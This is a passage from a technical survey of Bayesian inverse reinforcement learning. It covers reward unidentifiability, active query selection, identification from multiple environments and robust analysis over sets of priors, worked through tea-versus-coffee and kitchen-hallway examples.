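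An analyst needs evidence for such a zero point from outside the demonstrator's choices, such as a price list, or must already know most of the rewards. In another example from Bajgar and colleagues, the planner knows every reward in a small grid almost exactly, except for one cell on the shortest route to the goal. Under the mean reward, the route through that cell is worth 8.0 and the route around it is worth 5.2. Subtracting two standard deviations lowers the value of the shorter route to 2.7, so the cautious agent goes around. The return for going around is nearly the same under every hypothesis, so the comparison doesn't depend on an arbitrary offset. However, subtracting only one standard deviation would leave the shorter route slightly ahead, so the agent's choice depends on the number subtracted.

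## Measuring uncertainty by the policies it implies

Anyone collecting demonstrations needs a measure of the remaining uncertainty to decide what to ask next and when to stop. The spread of the posterior over rewards can be misleading here because part of it comes from the within-class prior, so it can stay large long after the data have determined which policy is best.

### A floor under the variance

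In the drinks example, the variance of r₁ had one part that data shrink and one that they leave alone. The same is true of any quantity r computed from the reward function:

Var(r | D) = E[Var(r | φ) | D] + Var(E[r | φ] | D)

Enough data shrink the second part to zero. The within-class prior sets the first, which acts as a floor.

The floor is easiest to see in the sum r₁ + r₂, which is twice the midpoint m. The table assumes β = 1, independent Gaussian priors with σ = 1, and a person who chooses tea on 73% of mornings. It uses the normal approximation to the posterior of d.

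| Mornings observed | Standard deviation of r₁ + r₂ | Probability that coffee is better | Expected regret of serving tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 50% | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.41 | 11% | 0.03 |
| 30 | 1.41 | 1% | 0.001 |
| 100 | 1.41 | Below 0.001% | Below 0.00001 |

After 30 mornings there is little reason to keep asking this person which drink to serve. An analyst who kept asking until each reward had a standard deviation below 0.5 would never stop, because the standard deviation of r₁ can't fall below 0.71.

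Entropy has a similar floor when there are finitely many candidate rewards. In the earlier example with rewards A, B and C, a long record ruled out A and left B and C with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. The entropy of that posterior is 0.81 bits, although B and C predict exactly the same mornings. With continuous rewards, the joint entropy of r₁ and r₂ falls without limit as d becomes more precise, so a low value doesn't show that m is known.

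### From rewards to policies and regrets

Each reward function has a best policy, so a distribution over rewards induces a distribution over policies. The probability of a policy is the total probability of the rewards under which it is best. Each reward also predicts a softmax policy for the demonstrator, so the distribution over rewards induces a distribution over these policies in the same way.

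Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009), in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the softmax version. For each action in each state, they divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals and compute how likely the demonstrator's probability of taking that action is to fall in each one. They point out that a very uncertain reward need not mean an uncertain choice. For example, in a state with only one available action, every reward gives the same policy.

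The regret bounds in the previous section relied on another induced distribution, the distribution of a fixed policy's regret, which shows both how probable a mistake is and how much reward it would lose. If β is known, the within-class prior doesn't affect this distribution in the demonstrator's environment. If β is unknown, the rewards in a class differ in scale, so the regrets depend on the within-class prior, but the distribution over best policies still doesn't.

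*Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Melo and Lopes, 2013) goes further and removes redundant rewards. If two candidate rewards have the same optimal actions in every state, it deletes one and adds its prior probability to the other. The algorithm then queries states where the remaining hypotheses disagree most about the best action. Under some conditions on the noise and on how the hypotheses differ between states, the number of queries it needs grows at most logarithmically with the number of policies.

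The bound helps little if the prior allows every policy. With 10 states and 4 actions there are about a million deterministic policies, and Melo and Lopes note that each is optimal for some reward. If all of them are possible, the action in one state may reveal nothing about the action in another, and we have to observe the demonstrator in every state.

### A uniform prior on rewards is not uniform on policies

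The earlier example with two doors showed that a uniform prior on rewards can favour some policies over others. The effect can be much stronger in the kitchen and hallway example, which has four deterministic policies. Take γ = 0.9 and a uniform prior over all rewards whose L2 norm is below some limit. Each policy is optimal on a region bounded by two planes through the origin, so the angle between the planes gives its probability exactly:

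| Optimal policy | Prior probability |
|---|---|
| Go to the kitchen and stay there | 34% |
| Go to the hallway and stay there | 34% |
| Keep switching rooms | 30% |
| Stay put in either room | 2% |

Independent Gaussian priors with mean zero and equal variances give the same figures. Staying put in both rooms is rarely optimal because any loss from moving occurs only once, while the agent benefits from a better room forever. Staying is therefore optimal in both rooms only if they are almost equally good.

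Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) give a more realistic case in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*. They drew 3,000 weight vectors uniformly for a simulated driving task and compared each with one user's true weights. The errors in the weights were spread out evenly, but the errors in the cost of the resulting path clustered at a few values because many different weights produced nearly the same path. This clustering occurred even though the car could move continuously.

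A few observations in each room would usually be enough to correct these uneven weights.

### A joint prior on rewards and policies

In most of the methods so far, the reward and a fixed β determine the demonstrator's policy. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis treat the policy as a second unknown. They put a prior ξ on rewards and, for each reward, a prior ψ on the policies that a demonstrator with that reward might follow:

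p(R, π) = ξ(R) ψ(π | R)

The probability of the record now depends only on the policy. They prove that the posterior of the reward is

p(R | D) ∝ ξ(R) × ∫ π(a₁ | s₁) … π(a_T | s_T) ψ(π | R) dπ

so data affect the reward only through what they show about the policy. If ψ puts all its probability on one softmax policy for each reward, this is ordinary Bayesian IRL. Their experiments use a softmax whose β has an exponential prior with mean 1.

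The joint posterior distinguishes the demonstrator's policy, the best policy and the reward. For a person who chooses tea on 73% of mornings, the posterior of the demonstrator's policy π concentrates at 73%, while the best policy is to serve tea every time. The reward remains ambiguous in its midpoint and, since β is unknown, in its scale. This distinction also explains how the method could outperform the demonstrator. In 100 random problems, the best policies for the inferred rewards had a lower loss, measured by the demonstrator's own reward, than the demonstrator's noisy policy did.

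The sampling algorithm needs a correction before anyone reuses it with another prior. It proposes rewards and values of β from their priors, so the acceptance step should compare only likelihoods. As printed, the step also divides by the prior densities, which cancels the priors. This doesn't affect the uniform prior on rewards, but it would make the exponential prior on β flat.

### Asking where the policy is uncertain

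Lopes and colleagues use active learning to query the demonstrator at the state where the policy distribution has the highest entropy, averaged over actions. On a 15 × 15 grid where only the goal's position was unknown, this method needed about a third as many samples as random queries. It had no apparent advantage on a 10 × 10 grid with an independent reward for each state.

Lopes and colleagues attribute the difference to the prior. If rewards are independent, they argue, observing one state does little to narrow down the policy in others, whereas an Ising prior or a reward with few parameters connects the states. Later results suggest this is too pessimistic. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) found in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that well-chosen queries beat random ones on 7 × 7 grids with an independent Gaussian reward in each state. A high-reward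 cell affects the best action in all the cells around it, so the policies in different states are somewhat connected even when the rewards are independent. The 2009 test by Lopes and colleagues also used only 40 posterior samples, all near a single estimate.

Uncertainty about action probabilities can still be irrelevant to which action is best. Bajgar and colleagues give an example with β = 2 and two states. In the first state, one action is worth either 5 or 7 and the other is worth 1, so the first action is clearly better. In the second state, each action is independently worth 2 or 3, so either could be better. The entropy of the policy is 1.0 bit in the first state and 0.86 in the second, so a rule based on this entropy selects the first state to query.

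The problem is smaller than the numbers suggest. In the first state, the two possible policies choose the better action with probabilities of 99.97% and 99.999%. With fewer than about 3,000 bins, Lopes and colleagues' method would put both probabilities in the same bin, and under their actual rule the learner would then ask about the second state. The objection does hold for less extreme probabilities, such as when the learner doesn't know whether somebody chooses tea on 75% or 95% of mornings.

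A 2023 rule by Kweon and colleagues fails more badly. It selects states where the demonstrator's next action is hardest to predict. In one test grid, a "jail" cell traps the agent whatever it does, so a softmax demonstrator picks all its actions equally often. The rule chose the jail for every query and gained no information, while rules based on information gain found an optimal policy within 10 queries in all 16 runs. A rule that chose states with the most uncertain Q-values started well on this kind of grid but then fell behind random queries. Bajgar and colleagues explain that it kept choosing states whose uncertainty no demonstration could reduce.

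### Asking where a mistake would be costly

Regret-based rules account for how much return a policy could lose if the inferred reward is wrong. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, plan with the MAP reward and apply Brown and Niekum's regret bound to the resulting policy from each possible starting state. They then ask the demonstrator about the state with the highest 95th-percentile regret, and stop once that regret is below a chosen limit for every starting state. This limit can be reached in the demonstrator's environment, unlike a limit on the variance of rewards.

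In one grid, random queries needed 3.45 times as many demonstrations to bring the worst-case loss below 0.01. Choosing a query is also fast. It took 0.01 seconds in a version where the demonstrator criticises the robot's own trajectories, compared with 866 seconds for an earlier method based on information gain. Each query from the slower method was more informative, so the better choice depends on whether the demonstrator's time or computing time is scarcer.

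Brown and colleagues suggest dividing the regret by the optimal value to make the limit easier to choose, so that one can ask for a policy within 5% of the best. However, the result then depends on the within-class prior again. If the best policy is worth 10 and the robot's is worth 9.5, the loss is 5%. With γ = 0.9, adding 1 to every reward raises the values to 20 and 19.5 and reduces the loss to 2.5%, without changing any behaviour. An analyst could therefore pass the test just by choosing a prior with higher rewards.

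Choosing queries by tail regret can also select the wrong step of a task. In another example from Bajgar and colleagues, the agent makes two choices in a row. The two actions give rewards of 2 and −2 at the first step, and 10 and −10 at the second, but nobody knows which action gives which reward. With γ = 0.9, the tail regret is 22 from the first step and 20 from the second, because the first figure also includes the regret from a mistake at the second step. The query is therefore about the first step. If the agent is equally likely to start at either step, one reliable answer about the first step would lower the expected regret from 10.5 to 9.5, while an answer about the second would lower it to 1.

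Wilde and colleagues learn from comparisons instead of demonstrations. They look for two plausible weight vectors where the best path for each would have a high cost if the other were true, and ask the user to choose between the two paths. In their simulations, this method learned the desired behaviour more efficiently than a leading alternative, and its questions were easier to answer. But they define regret as a ratio of costs, which stays the same when every cost is multiplied by a constant but changes when a constant is added to every cost. For example, costs of 2 and 1 have a ratio of 2, and adding 8 to both reduces the ratio to about 1.1.

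### What information gain does and doesn't waste

The main alternative is to choose the query with the highest expected information gain about the reward, which is the expected reduction in the entropy of the posterior over rewards. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) object in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* that this can be wasteful, because many parameters may give the same reward and many rewards may lead to the same behaviour in the task that matters.

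Part of this objection is mistaken. Let D be the answer to a query, and let φ be the class that all the available queries together could identify. The reward determines φ, so the chain rule for information gives

I(R; D) = I(φ; D) + I(R; D | φ)

The last term is zero because all rewards in a class predict the same answers. An answer therefore carries as much information about the reward as about the class. So the rule wastes no queries on unidentified directions, which was its advantage in the QVIRL tests. Two analysts with the same p(φ) but different within-class priors will also choose the same queries, provided they compute the gain exactly.

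The rules that got stuck in the jail or kept returning to hopeless states measured how much uncertainty there was, whereas information gain measures how much an answer would remove. For a single observed action A, the gain is

H(A) − E[H(A | R)]

where H is entropy. In the jail, the action is very unpredictable, but it would be just as unpredictable if we knew the reward, so the gain is zero.

The rest of the objection is correct. Information gain counts every distinction between classes equally, including those that make no difference to the best policy. Suppose we know that somebody prefers tea to coffee, by either 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. We also know that they prefer one of cake and biscuits by 0.4, but not which. With β = 1, watching them choose a drink gives 0.035 bits and watching them choose a snack gives 0.028, so we would watch the drink choice if we were maximizing information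 gain. But the result can't change which drink we serve, whereas not knowing which snack they prefer lowers our expected reward by 0.2.

Ellis and colleagues replace the entropy with a measure of agreement f chosen by the designer. Their rule picks the query after which two random draws from the posterior, R and R', are expected to agree most. Writing q for a possible answer, it maximises

Σ_q E[P(q | R) P(q | R') f(R, R')] / E[P(q | R)]

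with all averages over the current posterior, so the same samples serve for every candidate query. The measure f can compare the rewards on the trajectories where they will be used instead of those shown to the user.

Their tests all involved such a transfer. The first used random trajectories with 15 features, 10 of which were distributed differently in the target setting. In the second, the reward was learned from queries about a feeding robot with one model of arm and used with another model. In the third, simulated users with random tastes compared comments from a Reddit forum about pets, and the learned reward was then used on a forum about philosophy. The new rule beat information gain in each test, and Ellis and colleagues report improvements of up to 85%. These results show that information gain doesn't account for which distinctions will matter in the target setting, but not that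 it wastes queries on equivalent rewards.

### Information about regret

The August 2025 paper by Bajgar and colleagues also uses information gain, but measures it for labels that compare actions. For each state and alternative action, the label shows whether the agent's current choice is at least as good, worse by less than (1 − γ)ε, or worse by at least that much, where ε is the total regret the designer will accept. The paper's rule, PAC-EIG, picks the query expected to give the most information about these labels. In the example with drinks and snacks, it would pick the query about the snack if ε were small enough, because the label for tea is already certain.

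They prove that, for any prior, the rule reaches regret below ε with probability at least 1 − δ after a finite expected number of queries. This was the first such guarantee for active learning from imperfect demonstrators, but its bound on the expected number of queries is extremely loose. For the kitchen and hallway with β = 1, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 155,000. The probability of success is calculated from the posterior, so the guarantee may not hold for the true reward if the prior is badly wrong.

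In practice the rule needed far fewer queries. On 10 × 10 grids with only two possible starting states, a version of PAC-EIG that weights each state by how often the agent visits it reached ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1 by the 50th query, with zero true regret. Without the weights, PAC-EIG did no better than tail regret or plain information gain about the reward. On 8 × 8 grids where the agent could start anywhere, all of these methods did about equally well. Plain information gain therefore seems to do much worse than the weighted version only when large parts of the environment don't matter.

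### Distances that ignore equivalence

A measure of how closely posterior draws agree also measures the posterior's spread. The average distance between two draws is small when the draws nearly agree, and a suitable distance is zero between equivalent rewards.

EPIC, published by Gleave and colleagues in 2021 and one of the measures that Ellis and colleagues use, first removes shaping by replacing each reward with

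C(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')]

where S, S' and A are independent random states and actions from distributions the analyst chooses. Substituting γΦ(s') − Φ(s) for R gives exactly zero. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between two such adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, which removes the scale, and reports √((1 − ρ)/2). The result ranges from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

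For tea and coffee, the adjustment leaves (d/2, −d/2), so the distance is 0 if two draws agree on the better drink and 1 if they don't. The average distance is 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability that tea is better. In the table at the start of this section, it falls from 0.5 to 0.19 after 10 mornings and 0.02 after 30, with no lower limit above 0. If cocoa is also available, rewards of (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1) are 0.5 apart even though tea is best under both. The distance therefore measures disagreement about the whole ranking, which can remain even when the best policy is clear.

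STARC, a later family of distances, also removes successor redistribution by using the environment's transition probabilities. Its distances are zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in that environment the same way.

This is also why a small STARC spread can mislead when the environment changes. The two rewards in the sticky-door example have a STARC distance of zero with the original door, although they lead to different policies once it sticks. Recomputed with the new door, the distance is above zero. Collecting more of the old demonstrations then can't shrink the spread to zero, again because they can't determine which of the two rewards is right. EPIC's adjustment doesn't use the transition probabilities, but the distance it gives depends on which transitions the analyst includes.

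A distance that was safe in every environment could ignore very few differences between rewards. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) considers a person whose general preferences θ, one number per state, are added to a known reward for each new task. Two versions of θ give the same optimal policies in all tasks only if they differ by a constant. Doubling θ can change the optimal policy, because the person would then give up more of the task's own reward for what they generally prefer. The distance between θ and 2θ is zero under both EPIC and STARC.

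## Ways to reduce or report the influence of the prior

The most direct way to reduce the prior's influence is to collect data that shrink the equivalence class. If the same person also acts in a second environment, their reward must fit both sets of demonstrations. Only the overlap between the two equivalence classes remains, and it can be far smaller than either class.

### What a second environment removes

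Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study demonstrators who maximise reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour. In a single environment, an analyst can pick any value function v and find exactly one reward that produces both v and the observed policy. A second environment adds a second unknown value function, but the reward has to be the same in both:

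log π₁(a | s)/β + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s')] = log π₂(a | s)/β + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s')]

These equations are linear in v₁ and v₂. If they determine v₁ up to a constant, they also determine the reward up to a constant.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a computable test for whether policies from two environments identify the reward up to a constant. For each action, the test places the matrices I − γ₁T₁ and I − γ₂T₂ side by side, where T₁ and T₂ hold that action's transition probabilities in the two environments and γ₁ and γ₂ are the discount factors. It then stacks the results for all the actions. With N states, the two policies identify the reward up to a constant exactly when the stacked matrix has rank 2N − 1. The test uses only the environments, so an analyst can run it before collecting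 any demonstrations. It also works for a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with a known β, because the same shaping changes generate the classes of equivalent rewards.

This example uses the kitchen and hallway again, with γ = 0.9. In the second environment, the door into the kitchen opens only half the time. The values of Φ in the kitchen and the hallway are k and h. The table shows how shaping changes each reward.

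| Action | Original door | Sticky door |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the kitchen | −0.1k₁ | −0.1k₂ |
| Leave the kitchen | 0.9h₁ − k₁ | 0.9h₂ − k₂ |
| Stay in the hallway | −0.1h₁ | −0.1h₂ |
| Go to the kitchen | 0.9k₁ − h₁ | 0.45k₂ − 0.55h₂ |

A change to the reward that cannot be detected from either set of demonstrations must have the same entries in both columns. The rows for staying put give k₁ = k₂ and h₁ = h₂, and the last row then gives k = h. One environment leaves two of the reward's four dimensions undetermined, and adding the second leaves only one, the constant shift.

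In the original environment, a reward of 1 for staying in the kitchen predicted the same behaviour as a reward of 9 for going there and −10 for leaving. With the sticky door and β = 1, the first reward predicts that the person stays in the kitchen 93% of the time, and the second predicts 14%. If the first reward is right, three observed choices in the kitchen will typically favour it by about 100 to 1.

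The remaining constant can still matter. Under the Gaussian prior with σ = 1, the probability that going outside is better stays at 7%, even after unlimited demonstrations with both doors. To learn the constant, the analyst needs demonstrations that include an option of known value. In the drinks example, the person could be allowed to refuse both drinks. If refusing is worth 0, someone with rewards of 1 for tea and 0 for coffee will refuse on 21% of mornings, while someone with rewards of 5 and 4 will refuse on 0.5%.

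### Different discounts, and deadlines

Two demonstrators with the same rewards but different discount factors can also reveal more about the reward than one demonstrator can. In a simulation with 10 states and 5 actions, Cao and colleagues first used only the policy for γ = 0.95, and reproduced the policy almost perfectly but not the reward. Adding the policy for γ = 0.25 recovered the reward up to a constant, with errors about a tenth as large. These identification results assume that the analyst knows the discount factors, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) notes.

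A deadline can help in a similar way, even with a single demonstrator. On the last step, a person who gets nothing afterwards considers only immediate rewards, so their choices show how the rewards of the actions in each state differ. One step earlier, they also consider which state they will reach, so their choices show how the states compare. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which this identifies the reward up to a constant, provided that the reward doesn't change over time and the analyst knows the final reward. In the kitchen example with the original door, two steps are enough.

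### Where extra environments fall short

Some parts of a reward remain unidentified however many environments the analyst uses. Rolland and colleagues prove this for rewards that may depend on a variable, such as the weather, that evolves independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state. For example, changing how often it rains doesn't reveal whether a person likes sunshine.

The ambiguity may be harmless, however. The same paper includes a 400-state model of a firm that invests under random productivity shocks. The matrix for two environments had rank 552, below the 799 needed for full identification. Yet any reward that fitted both environments gave the right policy in a third, where the shocks were much more variable. This happens exactly when demonstrations from the third environment would not narrow the class any further. Assuming that the reward was a weighted sum of three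 known features removed the remaining ambiguity, so the two policies identified the reward completely, including the constant.

Passing the rank test also doesn't guarantee that a realistic amount of data is enough. If the sticky door failed only once in a hundred attempts, the rank in the kitchen example would still be 3. But the difference k − h would affect behaviour about a fiftieth as much, so estimating it equally well would take roughly 2,500 times as many demonstrations. With far fewer, the posterior for k − h would stay close to the prior. Cao and colleagues recommend checking how close the equations are to losing rank. Rolland and colleagues add that small errors in estimated transition probabilities can make the test misleading, and they give a safety margin for when those errors are bounded.

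All of this assumes that the reward is the same in both environments, which is more doubtful when the demonstrators are two different people. The data provide a partial test of this assumption. With 10 states and 5 actions, two policies contain 80 free numbers, while a reward known up to a constant has only 49. If the two people want different things, usually no single reward will fit both policies.

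Villin and colleagues measured the benefit of varying the environment on random problems with 20 states. They learned a reward from 100 demonstrations, planned with it in 1,000 new environments, and recorded the largest loss. When the ten available environments differed from one another by about the same amount, this loss was 0.18 with demonstrations from one environment and 0.03 with demonstrations from all ten in turn. When some were much more alike than others, the losses were 0.24 and 0.20. Choosing the most informative environment each time reduced the loss to 0.13. Their guarantee for other environments includes an error that more data can't remove, which grows with the square of the largest reward weights allowed.

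### Experiments on a perfect demonstrator

A perfect demonstrator reveals much less in each environment, but an experimenter with enough control can make up for this. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward depends only on the state and that the experimenter can set any transition probabilities. Their method has two stages:

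1. Let the agent choose between pairs of states, and keep the winners until only the best state is left. Find the worst state in the same way.
2. For every other state, offer a choice between staying there for sure and a gamble between the best and worst states. Adjust the odds until the agent is indifferent.

If tea is best and coffee worst, and the person is indifferent between cocoa and a gamble with a 70% chance of tea and a 30% chance of coffee, then cocoa is worth 0.7 on a scale from coffee at 0 to tea at 1. One environment can contain such a test for every state, so the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For 100 states and an accuracy of 0.01, about 20 environments are enough.

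The reward's scale and additive constant remain undetermined. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability and consider it superficial, because in their setting, where rewards depend on the state and the process never ends, such changes never alter the best policy in any environment they allow. But the constant matters when a new option has a fixed value, and the scale matters when someone adds the reward to another one.

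When the experimenter can only choose from a fixed list of environments, one proposed method is to pick the environment guaranteed to eliminate the most remaining rewards. The method measures "most" with a distribution over rewards that can be any prior, so the prior affects which data the experimenter collects.

### Can data choose the prior?

An analyst who can't collect better data might try to learn the prior from the data already available. The usual method, empirical Bayes, chooses the prior with the highest marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data averaged over the prior. All rewards in a class have the same likelihood L(φ), so this average is

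p(D) = ∫ L(φ) p(φ) dφ

The marginal likelihood doesn't depend on the within-class prior, so two priors that give the classes the same probabilities have the same marginal likelihood for every possible record. If an analyst gives each prior a probability of 50%, no record will change those probabilities.

The four priors below all give the difference d between the rewards of tea and coffee a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, so choices between the two drinks cannot favour one prior over another. The last two columns assume the data have established that d = 1.

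| Prior | Expected reward for tea | Probability that nothing beats tea |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, means 0, standard deviations 1 | 0.5 | 24% |
| Independent, means −1, standard deviations 1 | −0.5 | 76% |
| Correlation 8/9, means 0, standard deviations 3 | 0.5 | 43% |
| Coffee fixed at 0, tea with mean 0 and variance 2 | 1 | 0% |

The same problem limits the tuning of a Gaussian process. For two states with fixed reward means, variance v and correlation ρ, the marginal likelihood depends on v and ρ only through v(1 − ρ). In larger problems, if the columns of B span the shaping changes, adding BCBᵀ to the prior covariance leaves the marginal likelihood unchanged for any covariance matrix C. Adding a shaping change to the prior mean also leaves it unchanged.

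A kernel with only a few parameters may still have a single best setting, but its effect among equivalent rewards then depends on the kernel's assumed form. Levine and colleagues' success on new highways suggests that such a form can be right, though data from the original roads alone could not have shown this. Their algorithm maximises over the reward and the kernel together, so it can break ties between kernels. It does so only by comparing the heights of prior densities, which is not evidence about the demonstrator.

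### Learning from many people

Hierarchical models, including those for Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning, treat several reward functions as draws from a shared distribution and learn that distribution too. If η stands for its parameters and i for the person, the marginal likelihood is

p(D | η) = Πᵢ ∫ Lᵢ(φᵢ) p(φᵢ | η) dφᵢ

Data from many people can show how preferences between tea and coffee vary, which improves the estimate for someone with few recorded choices. But if everyone chooses only between tea and coffee, even data from a million people provide no evidence about how the midpoint m varies among people with the same d.

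This changes if some of the people can also refuse both drinks. Suppose their choices show that, among those with d = 1, m has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. For a new person with d = 1 who has never had the chance to refuse, the probability that they would rather have no drink than tea is then 84%, compared with 24% under the first prior in the table. This within-class prior is based on evidence from other people, so the analyst has to assume that the new person resembles them. Schwarzer and colleagues' method can also learn a within-class prior from evidence, because it trains on behaviour paired with known rewards.

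### Allowing every within-class prior

Without such evidence, the analyst can report how much the answer depends on the prior. Giacomini and Kitagawa keep a single prior for φ, which data can correct, and allow every possible prior within each class. Updating all of these priors gives a set of posteriors.

Giacomini, Kitagawa and Read (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics*, explain how to summarise the set without listing its members. For each plausible φ, the analyst finds the lowest and highest values of the quantity of interest within the class. Averaging the lowest values over the posterior of φ gives the smallest possible posterior mean, and averaging the highest values gives the largest. The lower probability of a statement is the posterior probability that it holds for every reward in the class, and the upper probability is the posterior probability that it holds for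 at least one. Kline and Tamer compute the same two probabilities.

Suppose the rewards for tea and coffee must lie between −2 and 2, and that after 100 mornings the posterior of d is roughly normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.22. For a given positive d, the reward for tea can be anything from −2 + d to 2. Its posterior mean can therefore be anywhere from −1 to 2, depending on the within-class prior. A uniform within-class prior gives 0.5.

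| Statement | Probability, uniform within-class prior | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea is better than coffee | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tea is worth more than −1.2 | 99% | 82% | 100% |
| Tea is worth more than 0 | 67% | 0% | 100% |

A robust credible region contains the quantity with at least the stated probability under every posterior in the set of posteriors. Here the smallest 90% region for tea is −1.28 to 2. After 10,000 mornings it is −1.03 to 2, while the central 90% interval under the uniform prior is −0.85 to 1.85. Giacomini and Kitagawa prove that the range of posterior means converges to the identified set, and that the robust region has the right coverage of the identified set in large samples, provided that set has no gaps. This coverage removes the conflict between credible and confidence intervals that Moon and Schorfheide described.

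The method does not vary the bounds on rewards or β. If the person chose tea on 95% of mornings, d would be 2.94 and every prior in the set would make tea good, with a posterior mean reward of at least 0.94. Widening the bounds to −3 and 3 would lower this minimum to −0.06. Without bounds, the posterior mean could be any number.

The value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward. In larger problems, the limits for each φ can therefore be found with two linear programs if the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational with a known β and rewards depend on the state and action. In the kitchen example with rewards between −2 and 2, the value of staying in the kitchen can be anything from −10 to 20, so the demonstrations don't determine whether the agent should go outside. The best policy is much clearer with the sticky door. The agent repeatedly leaves the kitchen only if k − h is above 3.6, and stops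 trying the door only if k − h is below −10. The reward bounds keep k − h between −2.1 and 2.1, so going to the kitchen and staying there is best under every prior in the set. This holds for any symmetric reward bounds up to about ±3.4.

### Staying close to a benchmark

The full set includes strange priors, such as one that assigns probability 1 to coffee having the lowest allowed reward, whatever the difference between the drinks. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019), in *Estimation Under Ambiguity*, object that full ambiguity treats such a prior the same as a more sensible one and discards any partial knowledge the analyst has. They start from a benchmark within-class prior and allow only priors whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from it is at most λ. All of these have the same marginal likelihood, so the worst case can't come from a prior that fits the data badly.

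With d = 1, rewards between −2 and 2, and a uniform benchmark, the ranges are:

| λ | Possible posterior means for tea |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.23 to 0.77 |
| 0.17 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.5 | −0.32 to 1.32 |
| No limit | −1 to 2 |

An assistant that can also serve nothing will serve tea if tea's posterior mean is positive. The recommendation to serve tea holds for every prior within 0.17 of the benchmark, but some priors farther away reverse it. To make λ meaningful, the 2019 paper suggests choosing it to match a range that the analyst already finds credible. For example, an analyst who would accept any average between 0.23 and 0.77 for tea would set λ = 0.05.

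The range from −1 to 2 shows what the choices and the bounds establish without further assumptions. It doesn't require anyone to believe the most extreme priors in the full set, and few people would. The uniform prior's 67% probability that tea is good is harder to defend, because nothing in the person's behaviour supports that number over 20% or 90%. If the analyst has knowledge about the rewards, the neighbourhood is a better guide to a decision, and the full range shows how much of the answer comes from that knowledge. Giacomini and colleagues recommend reporting robust results alongside the standard ones.

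### Decisions without a single prior

A planner can also choose the action whose worst expected loss over the set is smallest. For the full set, Giacomini and colleagues prove that an action's worst expected loss equals its largest loss within each class, averaged over the posterior of φ. If the assistant can serve tea or nothing and the loss is regret, the worst expected loss is 1 for tea and 2 for nothing, so the assistant serves tea. If the loss is the negative of the return, it serves nothing, because tea could be worth −1. The planner therefore still has to choose between returns and regret. Because the planner takes the worst case after seeing the data, its decision rule may also be inadmissible, meaning that another rule does at least as well under every reward and better under some.

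A search of arXiv found no paper that applies these sets of priors to inverse reinforcement learning. The closest method, from *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025), isn't Bayesian. It chooses the policy, reward or other output with the smallest worst-case loss over all rewards consistent with the data. If that class of rewards is known exactly, this is the same as the minimax rule for the full set of priors, because the worst prior puts all its probability on the worst reward. Lazzati and Metelli call this smallest worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the data for the task. With regret as the loss and no randomising, it is 0 for choosing between tea and coffee, and 1 for choosing between tea and nothing.

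Two Bayesian methods have similar aims but address other problems. BROIL, by Brown and colleagues, protects against bad cases within a single posterior. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) uses a class of priors, but these describe how accurately the demonstrator understands the environment.

### A reporting checklist

The right-hand column fills in the checklist for a person who chose tea on 73% of 10,000 mornings.

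| What to report | In the drinks example |
|---|---|
| Model of the demonstrator and every hard constraint | Softmax with β = 1; rewards between −2 and 2 |
| Changes to the reward that the data can't detect | Adding the same number to both rewards |
| Results that hold throughout the class | Tea is better by 1.00 (90% interval 0.96 to 1.04) |
| Results that vary within the class, with their range | Tea's mean reward is 0.5 under a uniform within-class prior, and −1 to 2 under all such priors |
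| How the within-class prior was chosen | By assumption; no other evidence |
| Intended use, and how far the prior can move before the policy changes | Tea or coffee: the policy never changes. Tea or nothing: it can change beyond λ = 0.17 |
| Data that would settle the question | Mornings when the person can refuse both drinks |
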